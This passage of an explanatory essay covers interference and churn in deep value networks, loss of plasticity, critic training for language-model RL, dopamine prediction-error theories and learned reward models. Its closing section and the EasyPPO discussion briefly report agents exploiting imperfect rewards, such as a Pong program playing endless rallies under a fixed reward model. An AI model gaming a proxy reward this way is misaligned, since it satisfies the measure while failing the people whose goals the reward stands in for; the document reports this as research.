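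Experience replay breaks up these blocks. DQN stores its experiences and trains on small random batches of them, so updates for old situations keep correcting the side effects of updates for new ones. But the stored experiences come from older policies, and learning from a different policy's experiences is one of the three ingredients of divergence.

### Weak interference in value-trained networks

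*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) compared networks that learned from fixed answers with networks that learned by bootstrapping. Some networks classified whole photographs from labelled examples. Others controlled an agent that saw only a small window of each photograph, could move the window or guess the answer, and learned only from rewards.

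The researchers measured how much the gradients for different inputs overlapped, and how much worse each network did on new photographs than on training ones. Given enough training photographs, classifiers with less overlap tended to have a smaller performance gap. In the value-trained agents, less overlap went with a larger gap, as if they were memorizing each case separately, but this correlation was weak when the researchers pooled all the training-set sizes. Networks trained to predict fixed target numbers showed a pattern similar to the agents', so bootstrapping may not be the whole cause.

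Their experiments with three Atari games give more direct evidence. They trained networks on recordings of an expert program and measured how each update changed the error at moments up to 30 steps earlier or later. When the network learned from the expert's fixed value estimates, an update also improved the estimates for nearby moments. This benefit was less than a tenth as large when the network learned by Q-learning.

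Bengio and colleagues suggest that when a network bootstraps, errors at neighbouring moments often have opposite signs. Suppose there is no reward or discounting. If successive estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each is 1 below the next, so raising them all together reduces every error. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors alternate between 1 and −1, so a network that moves neighbouring estimates together improves half of them and worsens the rest. Training may therefore reduce how much an update to one estimate changes its neighbours, although Bengio and colleagues say that a full explanation is still lacking.

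They also varied how much the network bootstrapped, using a setting called λ (not the λ of the Rescorla-Wagner rule). At λ = 0 the target relies on the next estimate, and at λ = 1 it is the actual total reward. The gradients of neighbouring moments became more similar as λ approached 1.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical reason why bootstrapping might separate the values of neighbouring situations. For example, two situations might always lead to each other, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1. If both estimates are too high by 1, each target is too high by 0.9, so the error is only −0.1 and an update removes 1 per cent of the mistake. If one estimate is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the errors are −1.9 and 1.9, and an update removes 19 per cent. After 20 updates of both situations, 82 per cent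 of the shared mistake remains, but only about 1 per cent of the opposite mistakes. Learning from the actual total reward would leave 12 per cent in both cases.

With bootstrapping, a network thus learns sharp differences in value between successive situations before it learns their general level. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting these differences first leads the network to learn features that distinguish between situations.

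To test this, they updated a network on one stored situation at a time, always from the same starting weights, and recorded how each update changed all the estimates. They summarized the results with an "update rank", roughly the number of independent patterns of change. The rank is 1 for a network with a single weight and highest for a table, where every entry changes separately.

In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank rose during training until its updates looked much like those of a table. Without rewards, the rank stayed low. The researchers then studied agents with separate value and policy networks, training the policy by a policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely without learning values for them. Early in training, the value network had the higher rank in every game, so its updates spread less. Later, the policy network sometimes had the higher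 rank.

Weak interference may make learning more stable but leave an agent poorly prepared for new situations. Lyle and colleagues partly remedied this by training a fresh network to imitate the finished agent. The new network never had to fit the early bootstrapped targets, and in several games it did better than the original agent on levels that neither had seen.

### Churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that one update often changes what an agent prefers to do in other situations, which is unexpected if updates in value-trained networks spread so little. In Double DQN, a single update on 32 stored experiences changed the highest-valued action in about 9 per cent of situations. At roughly this rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action in each situation about a million times. Even when the agent was playing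 Pong almost perfectly, each update still changed its preferred action in about 5 per cent of situations.

The researchers asked more than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in a tenth of situations. Their median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

They called these rapid changes churn and tested several possible causes. Churn changed little when they trained on a fixed set of experiences or replaced bootstrapped targets with actual total rewards. It fell sharply only when they froze the earlier layers, so that the network could learn only a weighted sum of fixed features. They concluded that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a deep network in which every weight can affect the output in every situation.

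This is compatible with weak interference, because Bengio and Lyle measured how much values change and in what patterns, while Schaul counted changes in which action has the highest value. If two actions have values of 5.00 and 4.99, a side effect as small as 0.02 on one of them can reverse their order. In line with this, a method that widened the gaps between action values reduced churn substantially.

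The unchanged churn without bootstrapping is harder to explain, because Bengio's results suggest that removing bootstrapping should have increased interference. One possible reason is that Schaul and colleagues changed the targets only after 50 million frames of ordinary training. By then, bootstrapping had already shaped the network's features.

### Reducing churn

Churn can be useful because it makes an agent try different actions. Double DQN normally also takes a random action 1 per cent of the time. In many games, Schaul's agents learned well without these random actions, but most failed when the researchers also removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour. Agents kept most of the benefit with much less churn, when they chose actions with a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates.

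*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) defines churn more broadly, as the average change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the training batch. Tang and Berseth argue that churn can compound. A side effect on one value can change the preferred action, which changes the target of the next update, and that update has side effects of its own.

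A method called CHAIN limits how much each update changes a network's outputs for experiences outside the training batch. It draws a second batch of experiences at each update and penalizes the squared difference between the network's current outputs for that batch and its outputs one update earlier. The network can still learn from the first batch. For a policy, the penalty applies to changes in the choice of actions.

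Double DQN learned faster and scored higher with CHAIN in a set of simplified Atari games. CHAIN also produced large gains when Tang and Berseth used bigger networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The table shows average scores over six runs for three simulated walkers.

| Body | PPO, ordinary network | PPO, network four times wider | Wider network with CHAIN |
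|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,238 | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 1,620 | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d | 3,317 | 3,795 | 4,668 |

PPO enforces its limit only for the situations in the current batch, so churn can push the policy past the limit in other situations undetected. This is a plausible reason for the gains.

The evidence that changes in value estimates do harm is more mixed. In two methods that train a policy with a separate critic, reducing churn in the critic helped only slightly, while reducing it in the policy often helped more. Tang and Berseth suggest that frozen target networks already limit the critic's side effects. When they trained agents on fixed recordings of maze runs, both versions of CHAIN improved most scores but lowered some. CHAIN also penalizes useful generalization, because its penalty applies to side effects that correct an estimate as well as those that worsen it.

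Schaul and colleagues mention, as loosely related work, animal recordings in which the brain's response to the same stimulus drifts over days or weeks. For now this is only an analogy, because the recordings came from areas that process sights and smells, and a change in how neurons represent a smell does not have to change the value the animal gives it.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

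Long training can also make a network less able to change its estimates. Lyle (2022) called this capacity loss in her thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, and found that networks in reinforcement learning became worse at fitting new targets as training went on. In a simpler test with a series of tasks on handwritten digits, the loss was greatest in small networks built from a common type of unit that outputs 0 whenever its input is negative. Other researchers, including Dohare and colleagues, call the problem loss of plasticity.

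The gradient-overlap formula shows two ways this can happen. First, gradients can vanish. A unit that outputs 0 for every input passes on no gradient, so even a large prediction error leaves its weights unchanged. Second, gradients can become too similar. If s and s′ both had the features (1, 1, 0), the network could raise or lower their values together but could never learn that one is worth 1 and the other 0.

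Loss of plasticity complicates any test of whether a learned value has faded. If a network keeps a high estimate for a cue long after reward has stopped, it may have a low learning rate, or it may no longer be able to learn that the reward has gone. An experimenter could tell these apart by training the network on an unrelated new task and comparing its progress with that of a newly initialized network with the same learning rate.

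Researchers have proposed several cures:

- Resetting some or all of the weights restores the ability to learn, and the agent can then relearn from its stored experience.
- Normalization keeps the signals inside the network within a steady range.
- Lyle's method adds a penalty that protects the network's features during training.
- CHAIN may help as well, because it pushes the overlap between different situations towards 0 and so keeps their gradients from becoming too alike.

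Tang and Berseth describe resets and normalization as simple and effective, particularly for agents that make many updates for each new experience. Such agents learn more from their stored experience, but their ability to learn can also collapse, so replay gives old values only limited protection.

### Training language models without a critic

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the situation is the question plus the tokens generated so far. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

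PPO trains the language model with a critic, which estimates the final reward from each point in the answer. If the estimate jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 after a certain step, that step deserves credit. But the critic is usually another full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The same survey reports that methods without a critic have become the default for language models, while methods with value estimates dominate the rest of reinforcement learning.

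The best-known method without a critic is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. It samples several answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. If one of four answers is correct, the average reward is 0.25. Before any rescaling, every token in the correct answer gets a credit of 0.75, whether or not it helped reach the answer, and every token in the others gets −0.25.

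GRPO has no value estimates that could drift, but interference remains. The language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so rewarding one kind of answer can change the others.

### Why critics failed on long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used ordinary PPO to train a model that reasons at length before answering. Its answers soon became much shorter and its scores fell. They traced this to two faults in the critic.

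The first was the critic's starting point. Engineers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. Such a network gives unfinished answers low scores, so the critic's estimates start low and rise as the answer nears completion. Every token then seems to have improved the answer, and the undeserved credit adds up most for the early tokens. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias taught the model to write shorter answers.

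The second fault was that the reward signal decayed. PPO commonly sets λ to 0.95, so 100 tokens before the end, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent, in the critic's target. Almost all of that target comes from the critic's own estimates. In an answer thousands of tokens long, the reward therefore has little direct effect on the early estimates.

Yuan and colleagues corrected the first fault by training the critic on answers from a fixed copy of the language model before the main training. To correct the second, they set λ to 1 for the critic, so that it learned from the actual final reward, and kept it at 0.95 for the language model. They tested a model with 32 billion weights on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

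| Method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and separate λ | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

All four results come from runs with the same limit on answer length. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, is larger partly because the 49.0 comes from runs that allowed longer answers. Even so, the table shows that a repaired critic can do better than no critic. More pretraining was not always better, and the researchers suspected that the critic began to overfit after about 100 steps.

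### Flat estimates and later repairs

Setting λ to 1 ends the bootstrapping but gives every token in an answer the same target. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics trained this way miss most of the changes in value within an answer. To estimate the true value of an unfinished answer, they had the model complete it at least 128 times and counted how often it succeeded. These values often jumped from one step to the next, while the critic's estimates stayed almost flat. *SPPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ten sampled problems, where the critic could not tell right answers from wrong ones until the last few tokens.

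Li and colleagues give two reasons for flat estimates. The first is that all the critic's estimates within an answer are trained toward the same target, which is the answer's final result. Suppose the critic estimates 0.2 early in an answer and 0.8 later, and the answer turns out to be correct, so the target is 1. The average squared error is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. Two estimates of 0.5 would give 0.25, so the training rule favours flat estimates for that answer. With unlimited data, though, it would favour the true values, because the later situation succeeds more often across many answers. The shared target can therefore explain flat estimates only together with limited data or some limit in how the network learns.

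The second reason is that gradients overlap. Two neighbouring points in an answer differ by a single token, so their gradients are nearly the same, and an update to the value at one changes the value at the other almost as much. The researchers confirmed that points closer together had more similar gradients.

To fix this, they trained the critic at only three points in each answer, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through, with a fourth near the end of long answers. In a model with 4 billion weights, this raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 37.6 to 45.6, compared with 39.3 for GRPO. In a model with 8 billion weights, the score rose less, from 48.5 to 50.5.

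When Li and colleagues chose the three points at random, the score was 36.6, no better than ordinary PPO. They take this as evidence that spacing matters. But three points chosen uniformly at random in a 4,000-token answer are rarely neighbours, and the closest two are about 500 tokens apart on average, so overlap between neighbouring tokens cannot explain most of the difference. Fixed points may work better because they always include one near the end. Adding the fourth point also raised the score and greatly reduced repetitive text.

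Engineers often discard answers that the model did not finish within the length limit. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, identify problems with this practice. Suppose a model finishes half its answers, 90 per cent of those are correct, and unfinished answers earn nothing. The true value of starting an answer is 0.45, but a critic that sees only finished answers learns 0.9. Training can then make unfinished answers more common while the measured reward goes up. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the unfinished answers in the critic's training data.

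Zhou and colleagues also address a form of interference. Questions with highly variable rewards produce large errors, which can dominate the changes to the critic's shared weights. Their method makes such questions count less in the critic's training.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines several fixes, including limits that keep the critic's estimates within the possible range of rewards. Using a single answer per question, the method matched or beat methods that compare groups of answers, and the paper concludes that critics are not an inherent weakness in training language models. The tests covered only mathematics and tasks graded against written criteria. They also did not count the extra memory and computation a critic needs, although memory was a main reason for dropping critics.

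## Whether dopamine carries one teaching signal or many, since 2013

A temporal-difference error is a single number, and the dopamine neurons in the 1997 monkey recordings seemed to send nearly the same signal to the whole striatum. Such a signal changes every connection that was recently active, regardless of what that connection was helping to predict. Suppose a rat hears a tone that predicts water and sees a light that predicts food, then finds an extra food pellet. With an error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the values of the tone and the light both rise by 0.1, so the extra food may also make the rat approach the water spout more eagerly. If the brain computed separate errors for food and water, the pellet would not change the rat's prediction of water.

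Separate predictions, however, would not by themselves produce blocking and overexpectation, which occur because several cues share one prediction error. If each cue had its own error, a light added to a noise that already predicts food would gain as much value as it would without the noise. A brain with many errors would still need some way to make cues compete.

### Varied responses in a virtual maze

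In *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (2019), Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues recorded from 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice, using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Each mouse ran down a virtual corridor while white towers appeared briefly on its left and right. At the end, it got water if it turned towards the side where more towers had appeared. The mice turned the correct way about 78 per cent of the time.

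| What the neurons responded to | Share of neurons (%) |
|---|---|
| Speed, acceleration or direction of view | 45 |
| Whether the previous trial had brought water | 31 |
| Position in the corridor | 30 |
| Towers | 25 |
| Whether the coming choice would be correct | 23 |
| Water at the end | 77 |

The neurons fell into five groups according to what they responded to most strongly in the corridor, and neighbouring neurons were more likely to belong to the same group. But all five groups contained neurons that responded to the water. The neurons' responses were therefore much more alike once the mouse learned the outcome than while it was deciding.

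The neurons also shared much activity that the task did not explain. A model based on the maze and the mouse's behaviour accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in a neuron's signal on average. Adding the activity of the other neurons recorded at the same time raised this to 51 per cent. Even so, a single broadcast error signal would not make some neurons respond more to towers and others more to speed.

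### A separate error for each feature

Nathaniel Daw and Ilana Witten, who worked on the maze study, later proposed with colleagues that each dopamine neuron computes a prediction error from only some features of the world. The Transmitter reports that Daw had expected the classic model to explain the maze data easily.

In this feature-specific or "vector" model, a situation's value is the sum of contributions from its features, as in the noughts-and-crosses program. Each neuron tracks the change in one contribution and also receives an equal share of the reward. In a simplified maze with two neurons, a tower might contribute 0.4 and the end of the corridor 0.6. The water is worth 1, and γ is 1.

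| Event | Tower neuron | Position neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tower appears | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The mouse reaches the end | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The predicted water arrives | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 0 |

The two neurons' responses sum to the ordinary temporal-difference error, which is 0 when the water is fully predicted. Each neuron still responds to the water, with one's activity rising slightly and the other's falling slightly. The model explains why responses vary in the corridor, where they depend on different features. Every neuron receives a share of the reward, which explains why responses become more alike when it arrives.

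The model also predicts that a neuron's response to a tower depends partly on how the tower changes the chance of a correct choice. A tower on the side that is already ahead raises that chance, while a tower on the other side lowers it. When the researchers went back to the maze recordings, they found that the neurons that responded to towers responded much more strongly to those on the side that was ahead. The dorsomedial striatum, one of the regions that dopamine neurons supply, also receives a dopamine signal for visual features. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes this signal as consistent with the model, but notes that it could instead come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. Joshua Dudman objects that the model matches the general pattern of the data but not the actual numbers.

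Separate errors in dopamine neurons may not produce separate learning in the striatum, because each axon branches widely there and the released dopamine spreads further. If the dopamine mixes completely, every connection receives the sum of the errors, and learning works as it would with a single error. If it stays partly separate, cues that use different channels should not block each other. In Kamin's experiment, a noise did block a light. This is some evidence against completely separate channels for hearing and sight, but he used shock rather than reward and did not measure dopamine.

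Insects may separate different dopamine signals more than mammals do. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* compares the varied signals in mammals with those in the fruit fly's mushroom body, a learning centre divided into compartments. In mammals, too, the type of signal often depends on which part of the striatum the dopamine neuron projects to.

### A spread of predictions instead of an average

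Dopamine neurons might also differ in how optimistic their reward predictions are. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes the prediction-error response as rather stereotyped, with neurons differing in only one parameter. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues proposed a distributional code, in which different neurons learn different predictions for the same cue. They reported that, in mice, the reward size at which the response switched from a dip in firing to a burst varied from neuron to neuron.

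The mechanism changes the update rule slightly, giving each neuron's prediction one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative ones. If a reward of 1 arrives half the time, the prediction settles at the positive rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The last column below shows what happens if the reward then stops.

| Rate for positive errors | Rate for negative errors | Settled prediction | After 20 unrewarded trials |
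|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

A steady reward of 0.5 would bring all three predictions to 0.5, so the learner can tell from their spread whether the reward is a gamble. The table also implies that extinction would be uneven, with the most optimistic prediction keeping over a third of its value after twenty unrewarded trials and the most pessimistic about 4 per cent. An experimenter who recorded from only a few neurons could therefore misjudge how quickly a cue's value fades.

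This code separates predictions by how favourable they are, not by which reward they concern. A neuron that predicts a lot of food could still use the same error as one that predicts a lot of water. The code also requires each prediction to be trained mainly by its own error, which is hard if dopamine spreads widely.

### Separate threads for separate rewards

In *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) tested whether dopamine neurons draw on one stream of predictions or several. Rats sniffed an odour and went to one of two wells. The well gave a drop of chocolate or vanilla milk after half a second or three seconds, then a drop of water five seconds after the rat arrived. The rats liked the two flavours equally.

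The researchers sometimes changed when the milk came. When a drop due at three seconds came early, the 120 neurons they analysed fired more, as expected. If the early drop had the expected flavour, firing did not dip at three seconds, just as it had not in Schultz's monkeys when juice came early. If it had the other flavour, firing did dip at three seconds, as though the rats had treated the early drop as a bonus and still expected the original one.

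A single prediction of value cannot explain the difference between these cases, because both flavours were worth the same. Cancelling every prediction once any reward arrives would not explain it either, because the dip after the change of flavour shows that one prediction had survived. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the neurons use several largely independent predictions. The evidence for the flavour effect is limited, however, because the difference in firing appeared only on the first trial after the change (p = 0.006).

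The experiment separates the predictions that feed into dopamine neurons, but not necessarily the errors those neurons send out. The same neurons responded to early chocolate and early vanilla, and the sizes of their responses were correlated, so a rat could track each drop separately and still send out a single error.

Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* that dopamine neurons in rats fired more when a reward had an unexpected flavour, as well as when it included extra drops. A prediction error based only on value should be zero when the new flavour is as good as the expected one. The response to flavour could help the rat update its memory of which food a cue predicts, but if the striatum treated this signal as ordinary reward, a new flavour would also raise the value of any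 cue that came before it.

### A cue that keeps its reward but loses its response

Other puzzling dopamine responses may depend on what the animal believes is happening between cues. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues trained 30 mice with two odours. Odour A came on 40 per cent of trials and was followed by water three times in four, while odour B came on 20 per cent and was never followed by water. Nothing happened on the remaining trials. The mice learned to lick after odour A, before any water arrived.

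For the next five sessions, one group continued as before. A second group got water on three quarters of the formerly empty trials, with no odour beforehand. A third group got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, always came first. In all three groups, odour A still led to water 75 per cent of the time.

The mice that got unannounced water licked less and less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it also fell. In the group warned by odour C, licking after odour A did not decline, and the dopamine response fell less. Both groups received the same amount of water, so the first group did not lick less simply because they were less thirsty.

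Psychologists often measure how informative a cue is by subtracting the chance of reward without it from the chance of reward with it. For odour A, the difference is initially 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. With the extra water, the chance of reward on other trials rises to 0.5, so the difference drops to 0.25. But it drops equally whether or not odour C comes before the extra water, so this measure cannot explain why the two groups differed.

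Temporal-difference learning can explain it if the waiting time between trials has a value of its own. The error at odour A is the odour's value minus the value of the moment before it. Suppose announced water is worth 0.6 when its odour appears and 1 when it arrives, and that waiting for the next event halves the value. Counting only the next trial gives these figures:

| Extra water | Value while waiting | Value of odour A | Error at odour A |
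|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Without warning | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| After odour C | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Unannounced water adds more value to the waiting time because it can arrive immediately, whereas after odour C the mouse still has to wait. The mouse also has to judge how far through the waiting time it is. In the model that worked best, the learner divides its belief between two states, "the last trial has just ended" and "the next is about to begin", and gradually shifts it towards the second.

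The mice's licking supports this. Mice that received unannounced water stopped licking after odour B and then slowly started again, as if they knew that nothing would come for a while. A simpler model with one fixed value for the whole wait would not predict the slow return. The more complex model also predicts a smaller dopamine response to odour A when a mouse is already licking in anticipation. The eight mice tested showed this trend, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

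The odour's value is 0.45 in every row of the table, so a shrinking dopamine response need not mean that a stored value is fading. In the extinction phase that followed, the fall in the model does come from the odour's value. The decline in licking while unannounced water was being given is harder to explain, because it should not have happened if licking depended only on the odour's value. Qian and colleagues suggest that the dopamine error may drive some of the licking directly. Licking after odour A also recovered at once when the unannounced water stopped, as expected if the mice had kept what they had learned about the odour.

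To address the possible objection that they had chosen the two waiting states to suit the experiment, the researchers trained small neural networks that received only the odours and the water and learned from temporal-difference errors. The networks reproduced the main results and developed activity that resembled the two states. The training method is not biologically realistic, but the results show that a learner could discover such states without a designer specifying them.

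### Searching back from the reward

In 2022 Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back and work out what caused it, rather than signaling a reward prediction error. They call the model "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR.

How often a cue is followed by a reward can differ from how often the reward is preceded by the cue. Suppose a bell rings before every meal, but only one bell in ten is followed by a meal. The model first learns the backward relationship, from meal to bell, then combines it with how common each event is to work out the forward relationship, from bell to meal.

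Namboodiri argues that his team's model also treats time more realistically. The classic model has to track how long ago every possible cue occurred, which he considers impossible for an animal. His team ran 11 tests and found that their model predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in all of them. In one test, mice repeatedly received sugar at unexpected times. Their dopamine response grew, whereas the classic model predicts that it would shrink as the mice came to expect sugar in that place.

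Extinction is another useful test, because once food stops, there are no rewards from which the animal can look back to the cue. The animal can learn that the cue no longer leads to food, but it remains true that the cue preceded all past food. The dopamine response to the cue should therefore fade more slowly than the behaviour. Jeong and colleagues reported that the dopamine response did outlast the mice's licking, which would fit well with the return of extinguished responses.

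A prediction-error theorist could reply that an animal can also keep the old value if it infers that a new situation has begun, as in the latent-cause models, or that behaviour might stop at a value that still produces some dopamine. In Qian's mice, the dopamine response to odour A fell over three sessions of extinction, as licking did, and recovered when the water came back. That does not rule out the backward-looking account, because its forward part also predicts a decline. Deciding between the two accounts would require comparing exactly how dopamine and licking change over time in the same animals.

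The comparison of announced and unannounced water is a clearer problem for Jeong's model. In both groups, half of all the water came after odour A, so looking back from the water to the odour gives nearly the same result for each. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced the difference they observed.

The neuroscientist Joe Paton and his colleagues reran the 11 tests and told The Transmitter that prediction-error models could explain most of the results, although they had not published this work at the time. Paton thinks Jeong and colleagues refuted one version of the theory, not the whole family. Namboodiri accepts this but objects that animals cannot use a different algorithm for each paper. If theorists can always choose new states or settings, their theory risks fitting any result. Qian's trained networks partly meet that objection,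 because the researchers did not choose the networks' states by hand.

Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, also reject the idea that animals learn from pairings alone. They argue that behaviour depends on how much information a cue gives about when reward will come. A light that cuts the expected wait from 60 seconds to 6 is more informative than one that cuts it from 12 to 6. Unannounced water shortens the average wait, so it makes odour A less informative. Announced water shortens it just as much, so this account also needs a way to include odour C.

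### Dopamine that climbs towards a reward

In 2013 researchers reported that dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches an expected reward. This rise, called a ramp, looks more like value than prediction error, since value increases with each step towards the goal while the error should be close to 0. Dopamine might then help an animal decide how hard to work as well as what to learn. Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues also investigated this double role in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation* (2019).

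In 2020, Kim and colleagues tested whether dopamine represents value by suddenly moving mice forward along a virtual track. Each jump produced a brief burst of dopamine, larger for longer jumps. If dopamine represented value, it should have risen to a new level and stayed there. Dopamine also ramped up more steeply when the scene moved faster. Both results suggest that dopamine follows the moment-to-moment change in value, as the temporal-difference error does.

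Value decay or uncertainty about position could explain why the error does not disappear with training. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, instead link ramps to how quickly events follow one another in the animal's surroundings.

A proposal from 2026 explains ramps by combining a fast and a slow way of estimating value. The fast one infers a place's value from the reward at the goal and the distance to it. The slow one is an ordinary cached value. The prediction error is

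δ = r + γ × (mixture of inferred and cached value at the next place) − (cached value here).

The inferred value appears only in the target because the error is used to correct the cached value. Suppose the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9, the inferred values are already correct, and the mixture is half and half.

| Steps from the goal | Error with cached values at 0 | Cached values half learned | Cached values fully learned |
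|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0 |

The error rises towards the goal, and the whole ramp shrinks as the cached values catch up. Guru and colleagues had found both effects in mice, which developed ramps within a few runs in a new place and lost them after long training. The proposal also explains why Krausz and colleagues found that, after one reward at a goal, the ramp was higher on the rat's next visit even when it came by another route. An inferred value for that route could already have changed, but an ordinary cached value could not.

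If this is right, inference can change cached values before the animal experiences a new reward. For example, a rat that remembers the food at the goal now makes it ill could begin to lower the values along the path before tasting any. The proposal assumes that this happens mainly when an animal is heading for a known goal, so it does not conflict with the finding that some cues kept their power after devaluation. So far the support comes from simulations of existing experiments, with the half-and-half mixture fixed in advance. The proposal predicts that silencing the frontal cortex's connection to dopamine neurons would remove the ramps and slow the learning of cached values.

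### Errors about actions, and learning without values

Some dopamine signals may not concern reward at all. Researchers have found dopamine neurons supplying the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, that respond to action prediction errors. An action prediction error is the difference between what an animal has just done and what it usually does in that situation. For example, if a mouse turns left when its habit of turning left there has a strength of 0.3, the error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the habit strengthens to 0.37, whether or not the turn brought food.

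This separates habits from values more completely than the other proposals do. A change in reward does not directly change the habit, which fades only when the animal begins to do something else. A rat might keep pressing a lever after devaluation because it has often pressed it, not because the lever has a high cached value. But repetition alone cannot determine which action the animal should try first, so another system still has to find the useful ones. In songbirds, dopamine signals errors in the bird's own singing, and here too the signal compares an action with a standard rather than a food reward.

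Other researchers doubt that dopamine signals whether an outcome was better or worse than predicted. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2021) report in *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency* that it tracks how noticeable an event is, good or bad, and resembles a reward prediction error only in some experiments. Such a signal could indicate when to learn but not whether to raise or lower a value. They recorded from only one part of the striatum, so dopamine could still carry a reward prediction error elsewhere.

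Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman go further and question whether the brain needs stored values. They propose that animals learn a policy directly, and that dopamine sets the learning rate. Dudman compares adjusting this rate to steering a boat, where large corrections help at first but later make the boat overshoot. The two researchers point out that dopamine neurons usually still respond to a reward after the animal has learned to predict it, whereas under the classic model this response should disappear. Uncertain rewards and decaying values can also leave a prediction error, however, which weakens this evidence.

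A learner can easily acquire a response without storing a value for any particular cue. In the simplest version, each reward makes the action before it more likely and an outcome of 0 changes nothing, so the response would never extinguish. One solution, which still needs no cue values, is to compare each reward with the recent average, much as GRPO compares an answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. When food stops, the first unrewarded presses bring less than the average reward, so pressing becomes less likely. The average then falls too, so later presses have less effect, and part of the response could survive a long extinction.

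Conditioned reinforcement is harder to explain in this way. A learner that recorded only which actions had led to food would have had no reason to press Skinner's lever, which produced only a click. If the click triggered enough dopamine to strengthen pressing, the brain must have stored something about the click that worked like a value. Paton thinks the brain may use both kinds of learning in different regions, perhaps policy learning in the cerebellum and temporal-difference learning in the striatum.

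## Learned rewards and lasting preferences in language models, since 2017

Many language models are trained with a learned reward. People judge a sample of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and its score becomes the reward for training the language model. The score stands in for human approval much as the click in Skinner's experiment stood in for food. A click stops being rewarding when food no longer follows it, but a reward model that nobody updates keeps giving high scores to the same kinds of answer, even if people no longer like the results.

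### Training a reward model from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the programs did. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model gave the clips scores r₁ and r₂, and predicted that a person would prefer the first with probability

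P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

If the scores are equal, P is 50 per cent. A lead of one point makes it 73 per cent, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scale has no natural zero.

The reward model learns from a prediction error. If a person prefers the first clip, training raises that clip's score, r₁, and lowers the second clip's score, r₂, in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the model's predicted probability of that choice. If the scores start equal and the learning rate is 0.1, r₁ rises by 0.05 and r₂ falls by the same amount. As in a value network, each comparison also changes the scores of clips that nobody has judged.

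In this system, the program practised while people compared clips of its latest attempts and the reward model learned from their choices. With 700 comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robot tasks. It also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, although nobody had written a scoring rule for a backflip.

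### Why a fixed reward model goes out of date

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a program that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, probably because the early clips, which came from an unskilled player, contained few examples of winning a point.

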